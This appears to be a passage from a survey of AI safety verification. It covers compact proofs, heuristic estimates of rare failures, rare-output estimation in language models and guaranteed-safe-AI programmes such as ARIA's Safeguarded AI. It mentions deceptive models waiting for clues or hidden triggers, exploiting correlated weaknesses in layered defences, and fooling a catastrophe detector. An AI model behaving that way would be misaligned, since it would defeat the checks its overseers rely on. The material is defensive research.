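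*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calculates that if the chance of at least one failure in deployment is 1%, and a disaster requires two failures instead of one, the chance of disaster falls to roughly 0.01%. This assumes that failures occur at random. Layers of protection offer a similar benefit if their weaknesses are unrelated, but a model that looks for weaknesses could wait until several layers are vulnerable at once. A developer who multiplies the layers' failure rates would then greatly underestimate the risk.

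## Can shorter or weaker arguments replace full verification?

Fully proving something about a network takes a lot of work, largely because the prover cannot simply assume that failures are independent. The prover has to rule out every way in which small effects in different parts of the network could add up to a failure. Some researchers shorten the proof by using knowledge of how the network works. Others assume independence until somebody finds a reason not to, and accept an estimate instead of a guarantee.

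### Proofs that use knowledge of the network

A compact proof is shorter than an exhaustive check because it uses an understanding of the network's mechanism. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to write such proofs for a toy task called Max-of-K, in which a network reads K whole numbers and must output the largest. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible sequences. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, from different random starting points. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

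The theorem to prove is that a network's accuracy, averaged over all sequences, is at least some number b. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument, written once, that a certain program never returns a number above the true accuracy of any network of this design. The second is a record of that program running on the network in question and returning b. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record.

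The simplest program runs the network on every sequence. It returns the exact accuracy but needs about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations, and each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of cases by 64.

The researchers examined the weights to find a shorter argument. They found that the networks attend more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 50, 7, 47 a typical network gives the 50 about 41 times as much attention as the 47.

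The first shortcut needs only part of this account. Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this design answers a sequence correctly if it answers certain sequences with at most three different numbers correctly. For 12, 50, 7, 47, the program only has to check the sequences that end in 47, contain a 50, and fill the other places with 50, 47 and either 12 or 7. It therefore works through combinations of three numbers instead of four. Still shorter proofs avoid these combinations by treating attention as depending almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, and putting a bound on whatever this leaves out.

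| What the program does | Operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Checks sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Uses the full account of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Uses a further approximation, with a crude bound on its error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second row uses about four million times less compute than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. In the rows after that, small further reductions in compute lower accuracy a lot.

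The trick in the fourth row addresses the same problem that makes interval bounds loose. Suppose one part of a network contributes −y to a score, where y lies between 0 and 10, and another part contributes y plus an error between −1 and 1 that averages zero. The total is never below −1. Bounding the parts separately gives −10 and −1, which add up to −11, because the first minimum occurs at y = 10 and the second at y = 0. Gross and colleagues first move the average of the second part, which is y, into the first. The first part is then 0 and the second is at least −1, so the bound on the total is exactly −1.

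Across 102 proof strategies, those that left less of the network unexplained generally gave shorter proofs. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. A tight bound from a short proof is therefore evidence that an explanation is right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means, and cites further work on the method from 2024 and 2025. Gross and colleagues noted that their proofs led to no new kind of insight into the network, and that the method had yet to be tested on larger models with more types of layer.

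The theorem bounds average accuracy over a finite set of equally likely inputs, on a task that takes one line to define. A bound of 95.3% allows errors on up to about 787,000 sequences. The proof is a worst-case guarantee for the sequences that the second program counts as correct, because it shows that the network answers each of them correctly, but it gives no assurance about the rest. The same approach could cover any formally specified score, including one that counts catastrophes, but it would rule out catastrophes only if the certified score reached exactly 100%.

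### Errors without a pattern

Gross and colleagues consider accumulating errors the main obstacle to extending the method. The attention pattern in their networks comes from multiplying several weight matrices. The product's leading component is about 600 times as large as the next, so approximating the product by this component alone causes little error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the theorem became trivial.

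If 10,000 errors each have size 1, their total could be as large as 10,000. If their signs are unrelated, most cancel and the total is typically around 100. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks the errors cancel for no short reason that a person could understand, and are simply noise. They suggest replacing the worst-case guarantee with a heuristic one about the typical case.

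### Presuming independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a common practice in number theory, which is to estimate how often two events occur together by assuming they are independent. A whole number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody can prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but if the two events were independent, the probability would be about 1/(ln N)². Between 10,000 and 10,100 this is roughly 1 in 100, so we would expect about one such pair. There are in fact four, beginning with 10,007 and 10,009.

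A gap of this size can arise by chance. An unnoticed relationship can cause a more serious error. The same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in such an argument account for chance but not for unnoticed relationships.

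In "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu use the term "heuristic argument" for an estimate that assumes independence wherever nobody has pointed out a dependence, and that is revised when someone does. They want a general program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. A proof checker gives no verdict until someone supplies a proof or a counterexample, while a heuristic estimator always returns a number. The paper lists six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. One is that its estimate for a sum equals the sum of its estimates. At the time, they knew of no estimator that had all six.

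They deliberately left out a seventh property, that every valid argument should improve the estimate. If two unnoticed correlations cancel each other, pointing out only one of them makes the estimate worse.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a network outputs the sum of 100 ReLU neurons, and an output above 60 counts as a failure. The network's inputs are random, and the weighted sum that each neuron receives follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A bell curve has no upper limit, so failures are possible, and the question is how often they happen.

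1. A ReLU with this input returns zero half of the time. Its output has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341.
2. Means always add, so the mean of the total is 39.9.
3. Variances add if the neurons are independent, and nobody has yet pointed out that they are not. The variance of the total is then 34.1, and its standard deviation is 5.84.
4. The total is roughly a bell curve too. The threshold lies 3.44 standard deviations above the mean, and a bell curve goes beyond that point in about 0.03% of cases.

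Now suppose someone reads the weights and notices that every neuron responds slightly to one shared input, which gives the weighted sums of any two neurons a correlation of 0.1. For a correlation ρ, the covariance of two such ReLU outputs is approximately ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π), which is 0.0258 here. This is small compared with each output's variance of 0.341, but each of the 100 neurons has 99 partners, so the covariances add 9,900 × 0.0258, or about 255, to the variance of the total. The standard deviation rises to 17.0, which puts the threshold only 1.18 standard deviations above the mean. The estimated failure rate rises to 12%, about 400 times the first estimate.

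Dependence between neurons can also lower the risk. If the neurons came in 50 pairs with exactly opposite weights, one neuron in each pair would return zero whenever the other was active. The variance of the total would fall to 18.2, and the estimated risk would fall to roughly one in a million.

### From a probability to the worst case

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center, which also produced the 2022 paper, explains how it hopes to use such estimates. Developers would attach a catastrophe detector C to a model M, as in the Center's earlier work on tail risk. They would then search for a distribution of inputs on which C often reports catastrophes, while training M to make those reports rare. Once catastrophes are very rare, random sampling gives almost no information for this training.

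Knowing the model's structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often C reports a catastrophe. Suppose C reports one exactly when three independent conditions all hold, and each condition holds for one input in a million. The probability of a report is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring it directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples, whereas measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million.

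If the distribution gives every input in the set X a probability of at least q, then a single bad input makes the failure probability at least q. A true failure probability below q would therefore mean that no bad input exists, which is a worst-case guarantee. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which would make q far too small, so this strict form of the argument is useful only for much smaller sets. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a looser version. Developers would choose a distribution that gives some probability to any input that could occur in deployment, including the clues that a deceptive model might wait for, and then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it.

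### Rare outputs in language models

Wu and Hilton tested several ways of making such estimates on small transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random text, including strings of hexadecimal digits and jumbled English and Spanish words. For each kind, they asked how often a particular target token would be the model's first choice for the next token. The targets had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with more than four billion random samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain random sampling would almost always have missed the target.

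Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a target appears for one input in a million, and only when the input starts with a word that begins one input in 1,000. Sampling only inputs that start with this word makes the target 1,000 times as frequent, and dividing the measured frequency by 1,000 gives the right probability. The first method raises the odds of tokens that favour the target, separately at each position. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs towards those that favour the target, using steps adapted from an automated jailbreak attack.

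The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers without needing to find a triggering input. The more sophisticated one splits each list of final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

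To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This formula gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 to one ten times too high, which suits a safety application.

The two importance sampling methods performed best. Of these, the random walk did better on the larger models, probably because those models' outputs depend more on combinations of tokens. The method that presumes independence came third, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

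Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that presume independence, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour and so fails wherever adversarial search fails. Training a model to lower the importance sampling estimate is also essentially adversarial training. They give the example of a model that applies SHA-256, a 256-bit relative of SHA-512, to its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is again infeasible, but anyone who treats the function as random can estimate that string's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶. Christiano and colleagues apply the same heuristic reasoning to whether some 256-bit input produces all zeros. Search and proof both fail on this question, but the heuristic argument puts the chance at about 63%.

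*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that, for the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero. The method based on splitting activations tended to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. For example, if z follows a bell curve around zero, z and z² are uncorrelated even though z determines z² completely. The paper introduces a method that breaks a rare event into stages that are each common enough to measure. A probability of one in a billion could be the product of nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten given the stage before.

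### Can structure beat sampling?

The Alignment Research Center has since set itself a more precise standard, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, some mechanistic method given a short explanation of the network's structure can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. A mechanistic method works deductively from the weights and the explanation. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, sampling extrapolates that result to the remaining inputs, while a mechanistic method does so only if something in the structure implies it.

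The explanation could simply contain the answer, so the principle requires accurate estimates for many randomly chosen versions of the question. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person, and it may be as large as the network. The Center also wants developers to be able to find it. In one version of the principle, an algorithm builds the explanation during training and uses about as much compute as training does, which would roughly double the total.

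The main published success concerns random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary layered networks with random weights and bell-curve inputs. Its method extends the worked estimate above and can track higher cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, as well as means, variances and covariances. Higher cumulants matter when estimating tail probabilities. ReLU outputs are lopsided, and correcting for this in the example with 100 independent neurons roughly doubles the first estimate, from 0.03% to 0.06%.

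For networks of fixed depth and large width n, Wu and colleagues proved that their best method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer events, where safety applications need it most. The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so the researchers could also use them instead of samples to train one network to imitate another.

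Depth is a problem for this method, as it is for verifiers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network with L hidden layers of width n and cumulants up to order K, the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. With n = 256 and K = 3, (L/n)ᴷ is about four in a million for 4 layers but about 1.6% for 64 layers. The Center and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve the method, with a planned prize pool of at least $100,000. AIcrowd describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and calls them "remarkably hard".

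### Explaining very small trained networks

Even very small trained networks are difficult to analyze. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The goal is to estimate each network's accuracy from its weights.

The smallest network in the Center's case study takes two numbers as input and has ten parameters. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions in which the network is linear. The weights guarantee the right answer in four of these regions. In the other two, the network compares the numbers using coefficients that agree to within about one part in 2,048, so it errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. The researchers used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.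 Estimating the error rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

For a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input, the researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries in the weights. They believe they more or less understand this network.

The network for ten numbers has 432 parameters, 16 neurons and an accuracy of 95.3%. Five of its neurons track running maxima, some of which leave out one recent number. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that nobody has explained. The researchers used the idea behind the five neurons to build by hand a larger network that reaches 99%, but they could not turn their partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. The Center writes that matching random sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough", even though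 GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters. Sampling is easy here, since 10,000 random sequences would measure the accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The approach assumes there is something to explain. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, by the Alignment Research Center, states a version of this idea as a conjecture about circuits.

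A reversible circuit turns each string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits, and never turns two strings into the same one. Let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about one in 1,024 of them would also end in ten zeros, so we would expect around 1,000 violations of P. The chance of no violations would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

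The conjecture is that there is a fast checker which reads a circuit together with a short hint, and for which

- every circuit with property P has some hint that makes the checker accept, and
- for 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

If the second condition had to hold for all circuits without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. As it stands, the checker may accept some circuits that lack the property, so it is not sound in the sense used for verifiers. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any pattern is estimated to have about a 37% chance of having property P. The circuits of this kind that have the property may have no other structure for a hint to describe, so the checker would have to accept this structure as evidence, even for circuits where the property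 fails.

If the conjecture is true, such a checker would check heuristic arguments roughly as a proof checker checks proofs. That would support the Center's belief that surprising behaviour in a neural network, such as its low error after training, always has an explanation in the network's structure. If the conjecture is false for an interesting reason, the Center says it may lose faith in this belief and change its research direction. Neither outcome would settle whether anyone can find the explanations, because a hint may exist but take far too long to discover.

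*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that a weak form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms under an additional assumption. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose using random neural networks instead of circuits. They show that wide networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU meets this condition only if its mean, about 0.399, is subtracted.

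### How far can developers trust an estimate?

The most obvious objection is that an estimate lacks the guarantee of a sound proof, which holds however unusual the network is. The theorem of Wu and colleagues limits only the average error over random weights, and a network that has learned to deceive is not a typical random network. The Center replies that an algorithm that follows the training process could build an explanation suited to the particular network. It hopes for strong accuracy guarantees, but these would hold on average over the randomness of training, and such a method for realistic networks is still only a goal.

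No full proof is available for large models, so developers currently have to choose between an estimate and random testing. A million random tests without a failure cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in ten million from a rate of 10⁻¹⁸. A method that could tell these apart, even imperfectly, would be an improvement.

A greater worry is that an omitted dependence may be the dangerous one. In the Center's example, three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, gave a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸. If a single hidden trigger caused all three, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. The samples used to measure the conditions might reveal this mistake, because three million runs would include about three in which all the conditions held. But if each condition had a probability of 10⁻¹² and the developers had estimated it from the model's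 structure, no practical amount of testing would reveal the error.

Training a model to lower its estimated risk could make such errors more likely. The training may remove the risk, or it may introduce dependences that the estimator does not account for. Training against a sound upper bound on the risk avoids this problem, because the bound holds however the model was trained.

The Center responds by setting a demanding standard for the estimator. The main form of the matching sampling principle applies to every possible setting of a network's weights, including those chosen to be as difficult as possible. The Center treats an estimate that is worse than sampling as a sign that the explanation is incomplete. This would be a strong safeguard if the principle were true and someone had found the explanations. But comparing an estimate with sampling reveals errors only where sampling can measure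 the answer, and it can't do so for the rarest catastrophes. The 432-parameter network also shows that researchers are far from a full explanation even where sampling works well.

Like full verification, estimation requires a definition of catastrophe. Wu and Hilton note that a search for deceptive models over a very wide range of inputs would need a definition so strict that no model could meet it by accident. The Center suggests building its detector from several copies of a capable language model, but acknowledges that a smarter model could fool the detector. It believes its research can address this problem too, though its recent results concern only estimating probabilities.

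Wu and Hilton point out that formal definitions can cover more than they first seem to. A developer could define "the model writes buggy code" by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains any bugs and counting every answer that ends in "yes". This definition is precise enough for an estimator, but, as with the poisoning classifier, the result would describe only GPT-4's verdicts.

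## How do provable-safety programmes bring verification back?

Verifiers and heuristic estimators both need failure to be defined in terms of a network's inputs and outputs. Since 2023, several research programmes have tried to define failure by its effects on the world instead. The network outputs a proposed action, plan, program or machine controller, and a separate checker compares the proposal with a specification over the states of a modelled world. These programmes mostly do not try to prove that a large network is acceptable on every input.

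Katz and colleagues' proofs about ACAS Xu covered the networks' advice but not the movement of the aircraft. If equations of motion were added, the property to prove could become "the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other". The frozen-lake experiment by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb already did this kind of verification on a small scale, combining a model of the ice, a specification about falling into holes, and a model checker that calculated the risk.

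If the checker examines every proposal before it is carried out, the size of the network that made the proposal no longer matters. The output filter in the poisoning example worked the same way, except that it checked a reply's wording rather than its consequences. Hidden triggers also matter less. Suppose the network contains Christiano's check for the factors of RSA-2048, and someone supplies them. The network then proposes a harmful plan, and the checker evaluates that plan like any other. If the proposal is a program containing the trigger, the checker rejects it unless there is a proof that covers every input to the program.

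### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of approaches its name. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where possible it should allow for more than can really happen.
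- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It should express how much risk a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- A verifier provides a proof, a bound on a probability or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The world model has to represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. A traffic model expresses Bayesian uncertainty when it gives a pedestrian, say, a 2% chance of stepping into the road. If nobody can justify a number, the model can express Knightian uncertainty by allowing the pedestrian to step out at any moment, and the car must then be safe whatever the pedestrian does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this second way when an accurate model of it would be too complicated to understand.

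Provable-safety programmes grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Levels in different columns are not comparable.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Judgements of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
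| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical formula with learned networks for some concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
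| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unsearched |
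| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to follow |

Level 5 for world models makes sense for properties that do not depend on the world, such as whether a program sorts every list correctly. A single system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above, but their definition allows weaker assurances than a proof that harm never happens. A verifier may prove that the probability of harm stays below some limit, or may only estimate such a limit by a method that approaches the right answer as computing time grows. An estimate covers cases in which nobody can find a proof or define harm formally. It is much weaker, because eventual convergence does not limit how wrong the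 estimate can be when the developers stop the computation.

Proponents of provable safety argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. They draw a comparison with bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison best supports their case for systems that engineers can describe as precisely as the loads and materials of a bridge.

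### A plan with ten steps

Suppose that an AI system proposes a ten-step plan for restarting a flooded pumping station. Each step could contaminate the water supply, and the specification allows at most a 5% chance that this happens at any point in the plan. If the world model shows that each step carries a risk of at most r, given that nothing has gone wrong before it, the total risk is at most

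1 − (1 − r)¹⁰.

With r = 1%, the total is 9.6%, so the checker rejects the plan. The AI system might then propose a slower plan that flushes the pipes between steps. If this lowers r to 0.4%, the total is 3.9% and the plan passes. The highest value of r that would pass is about 0.51%.

This calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent, because r is an upper bound on the risk of each step whatever happened earlier. If the model can only narrow a step's risk to between 0.3% and 0.6%, a sound checker has to use 0.6%. The total is then 5.8%, and the checker rejects a plan that may be acceptable.

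The same formula can allow for mistakes in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, the chance that the model is wrong at some point in the ten steps is at most 1.0%. Adding this to 3.9% gives 4.9%, which only just passes.

The specification is easy to get wrong, even in this simple case. If the water company runs 20 such plans in a year, each with a 3.9% risk, the chance of at least one contamination is 55%, even though the checker correctly approved every plan. A limit for the whole year would have to cover all 200 steps, which allows a risk of about 0.026% for each step. For this kind of reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to state an accepted yearly accident rate.

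A fixed limit can also forbid the best available choice. Suppose leaving the station flooded carries a 7% risk of contamination. A plan with a 5.5% risk would be safer, but the checker would reject it for exceeding the limit. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives an alternative specification that limits the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This also answers part of Shah's objection to judging systems by outcomes. The stranger who poisons the user's dinner does so whether or not the assistant works on the spreadsheet, so the comparison does not count that harm against the assistant. However, the world model must be able to predict what would have happened without the system.

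### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

The checker in this example needs ten risk limits and one short calculation. If 20 actions are possible at each step, there are about 10 trillion ten-step plans, and finding a good one may take a long search. The AI system does this search, and the checker only has to examine the plan it receives.

A certificate can extend this division of labour to systems that run indefinitely. Suppose a crane's controller steadies a swinging load. Let x be the load's distance from the centre and y its speed, in suitable units. One second later, the physics and the controller together give

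new x = 0.8x + 0.5y

new y = −0.5x + 0.8y.

The specification requires that, from any start with x² + y² ≤ 1, the load stays within 1 unit of the centre at every later second. Simulation can't settle this, since there are infinitely many starting points and seconds to check. Following x alone doesn't help either, because the load can move away from the centre. From x = 0.8 and y = 0.6, its distance grows from 0.8 to 0.94.

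Suppose someone supplies V = x² + y² as a certificate. Squaring the two formulas and adding them gives 0.64x² + 0.8xy + 0.25y² + 0.25x² − 0.8xy + 0.64y², which is 0.89V. V therefore falls by 11% every second, so neither it nor the distance can ever exceed 1. Checking this took a line of algebra, but finding V takes insight or trial and error, and a plausible guess can fail. For example, |x| + |y| rises from 1 to 1.3 in the first second if the load starts at x = 1 and y = 0.

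A quantity like this, which always falls as the system runs, is called a Lyapunov function. For complicated systems, developers can train a small network to serve as the certificate. Ammann describes AI doing the search and a small, trusted checker verifying the result. Nobody has to trust whoever found the certificate, because a wrong one fails the check. Similarly, a checker for ordinary mathematical proofs lets people rely on proofs far too long to read, and Dalrymple and colleagues put its size at a few hundred lines of human-written code.

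Certificates that are neural networks are harder to check than the crane's, because a verifier has to prove that the quantity falls, or meets some other condition, throughout a region. This is ordinary neural network verification on a much smaller network. It already works for simulated machines with a few inputs, such as the control tasks in the 2026 verification competition, where three tools settled all 12 instances. Six of these were refutations, and a developer can use the counterexamples to train a better controller or certificate.

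### Three plans for the same architecture

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed one of the most ambitious provable-safety programmes in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, their approach starts with hardware. Sensors, memory chips and processors would come with proofs, based on physics, that they meet their specifications, and would be certain to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would then combine these parts into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. The approach starts with hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified software by exploiting physical properties of the hardware it runs on.

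This approach has useful applications that need no definition of human values. Tegmark and Omohundro propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a fixed time. For more capable systems, they would replace neural networks with ordinary programs, either written by AI or extracted from a trained network, and verify those programs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, gives the example of a physicist who can usually write down a method she has discovered for steering a rocket, but not the method she uses to recognise her mother. Replacing networks with programs gives up abilities like recognising her mother.

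David Dalrymple's plan, Safeguarded AI, keeps the powerful network and adds a gatekeeper. People and AI systems write a mathematical model of one application, such as an electricity grid, and a specification. The AI system has to supply a certificate with each controller or decision it proposes, and the gatekeeper allows the proposal only if the certificate passes. If the system meets conditions that the mathematical model did not predict, a simpler backup takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off is not always safe, for example when the system is driving a car.

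Bengio's version learns the world model from data and keeps many candidate theories, each weighted by its probability given the evidence. If one theory of the pumping station, weighted at 90%, puts a plan's risk at 1%, and another, weighted at 10%, puts it at 60%, the weighted average is 6.9%. The checker therefore rejects the plan, even though it looks safe under the most likely theory.

Calculating the exact weights usually takes far too much computation, so Bengio would train a large network to approximate them. More training should bring the network closer to the correct weights, but an undertrained network might give the second theory a weight of only 2%. The estimated risk would then be 2.2%, and the plan would pass. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest continuing the training while the system is in use, or at least estimating the network's error by sampling. This approach gives the weaker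 kind of assurance described above, but it can start from data in areas where nobody can write a model by hand.

| | *Provably Safe Systems* | Safeguarded AI, as first planned | Bengio's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets checked | Hardware, and programs that replace networks | Proposals from a powerful AI in one application | Proposed actions of other AI systems |
| World model | Verified abstractions of physical laws | Models that people and AI write for the application | Many theories learned from data, with weights |
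| Assurance | Proof | Certificate, including for limits on the probability of harm | Estimated probability that improves with computation |
| Main expense | Building and verifying models from physics upwards | Writing a model and a specification for every application | Training until the weights are accurate enough |

Other work tries to combine the second and third columns. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier research in which the error between a learned model and its abstraction can be measured.

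### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

Safeguarded AI became a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Work began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and so help build an international consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

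ARIA has since changed that aim considerably. It had set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a non-profit to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped the selection shortly before applications closed because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon appear without its help. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. The agency moved the money to the programme's mathematical tools.

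ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. The programme had assumed that developers might not openly release the riskiest AI systems, so a gatekeeper could be the normal way to use them. ARIA now considers this assumption false. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple remains as technical adviser. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told *The Guardian* that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best option was to control and limit the damage.

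ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Under its rolling call, teams use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each result. In late 2026, ARIA had not yet announced the first-round teams. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

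HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent for this. It used formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, on real vehicles. Ammann reports that these components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. She also notes that the effort needed for such proofs has scaled poorly with system size, and ARIA hopes AI will change that. HACMS is strong evidence that proofs can protect software with a clear specification, but weaker evidence for a gatekeeper around a general AI system, because nobody had to model the consequences of an open-ended plan.

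The rest of the programme's output so far is mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Their work should lead to a single definition about as long as a dissertation. One application team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now developing tools with companies, but its work is still some way from a measured safety guarantee for an AI system in use.

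Bengio's version has recently received much more money. He launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD 300 million from Canada and Germany for Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without goals of its own. The money will pay for researchers, computing infrastructure and an office in Berlin. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes the planned system as a monitor and guardrail for AI agents.

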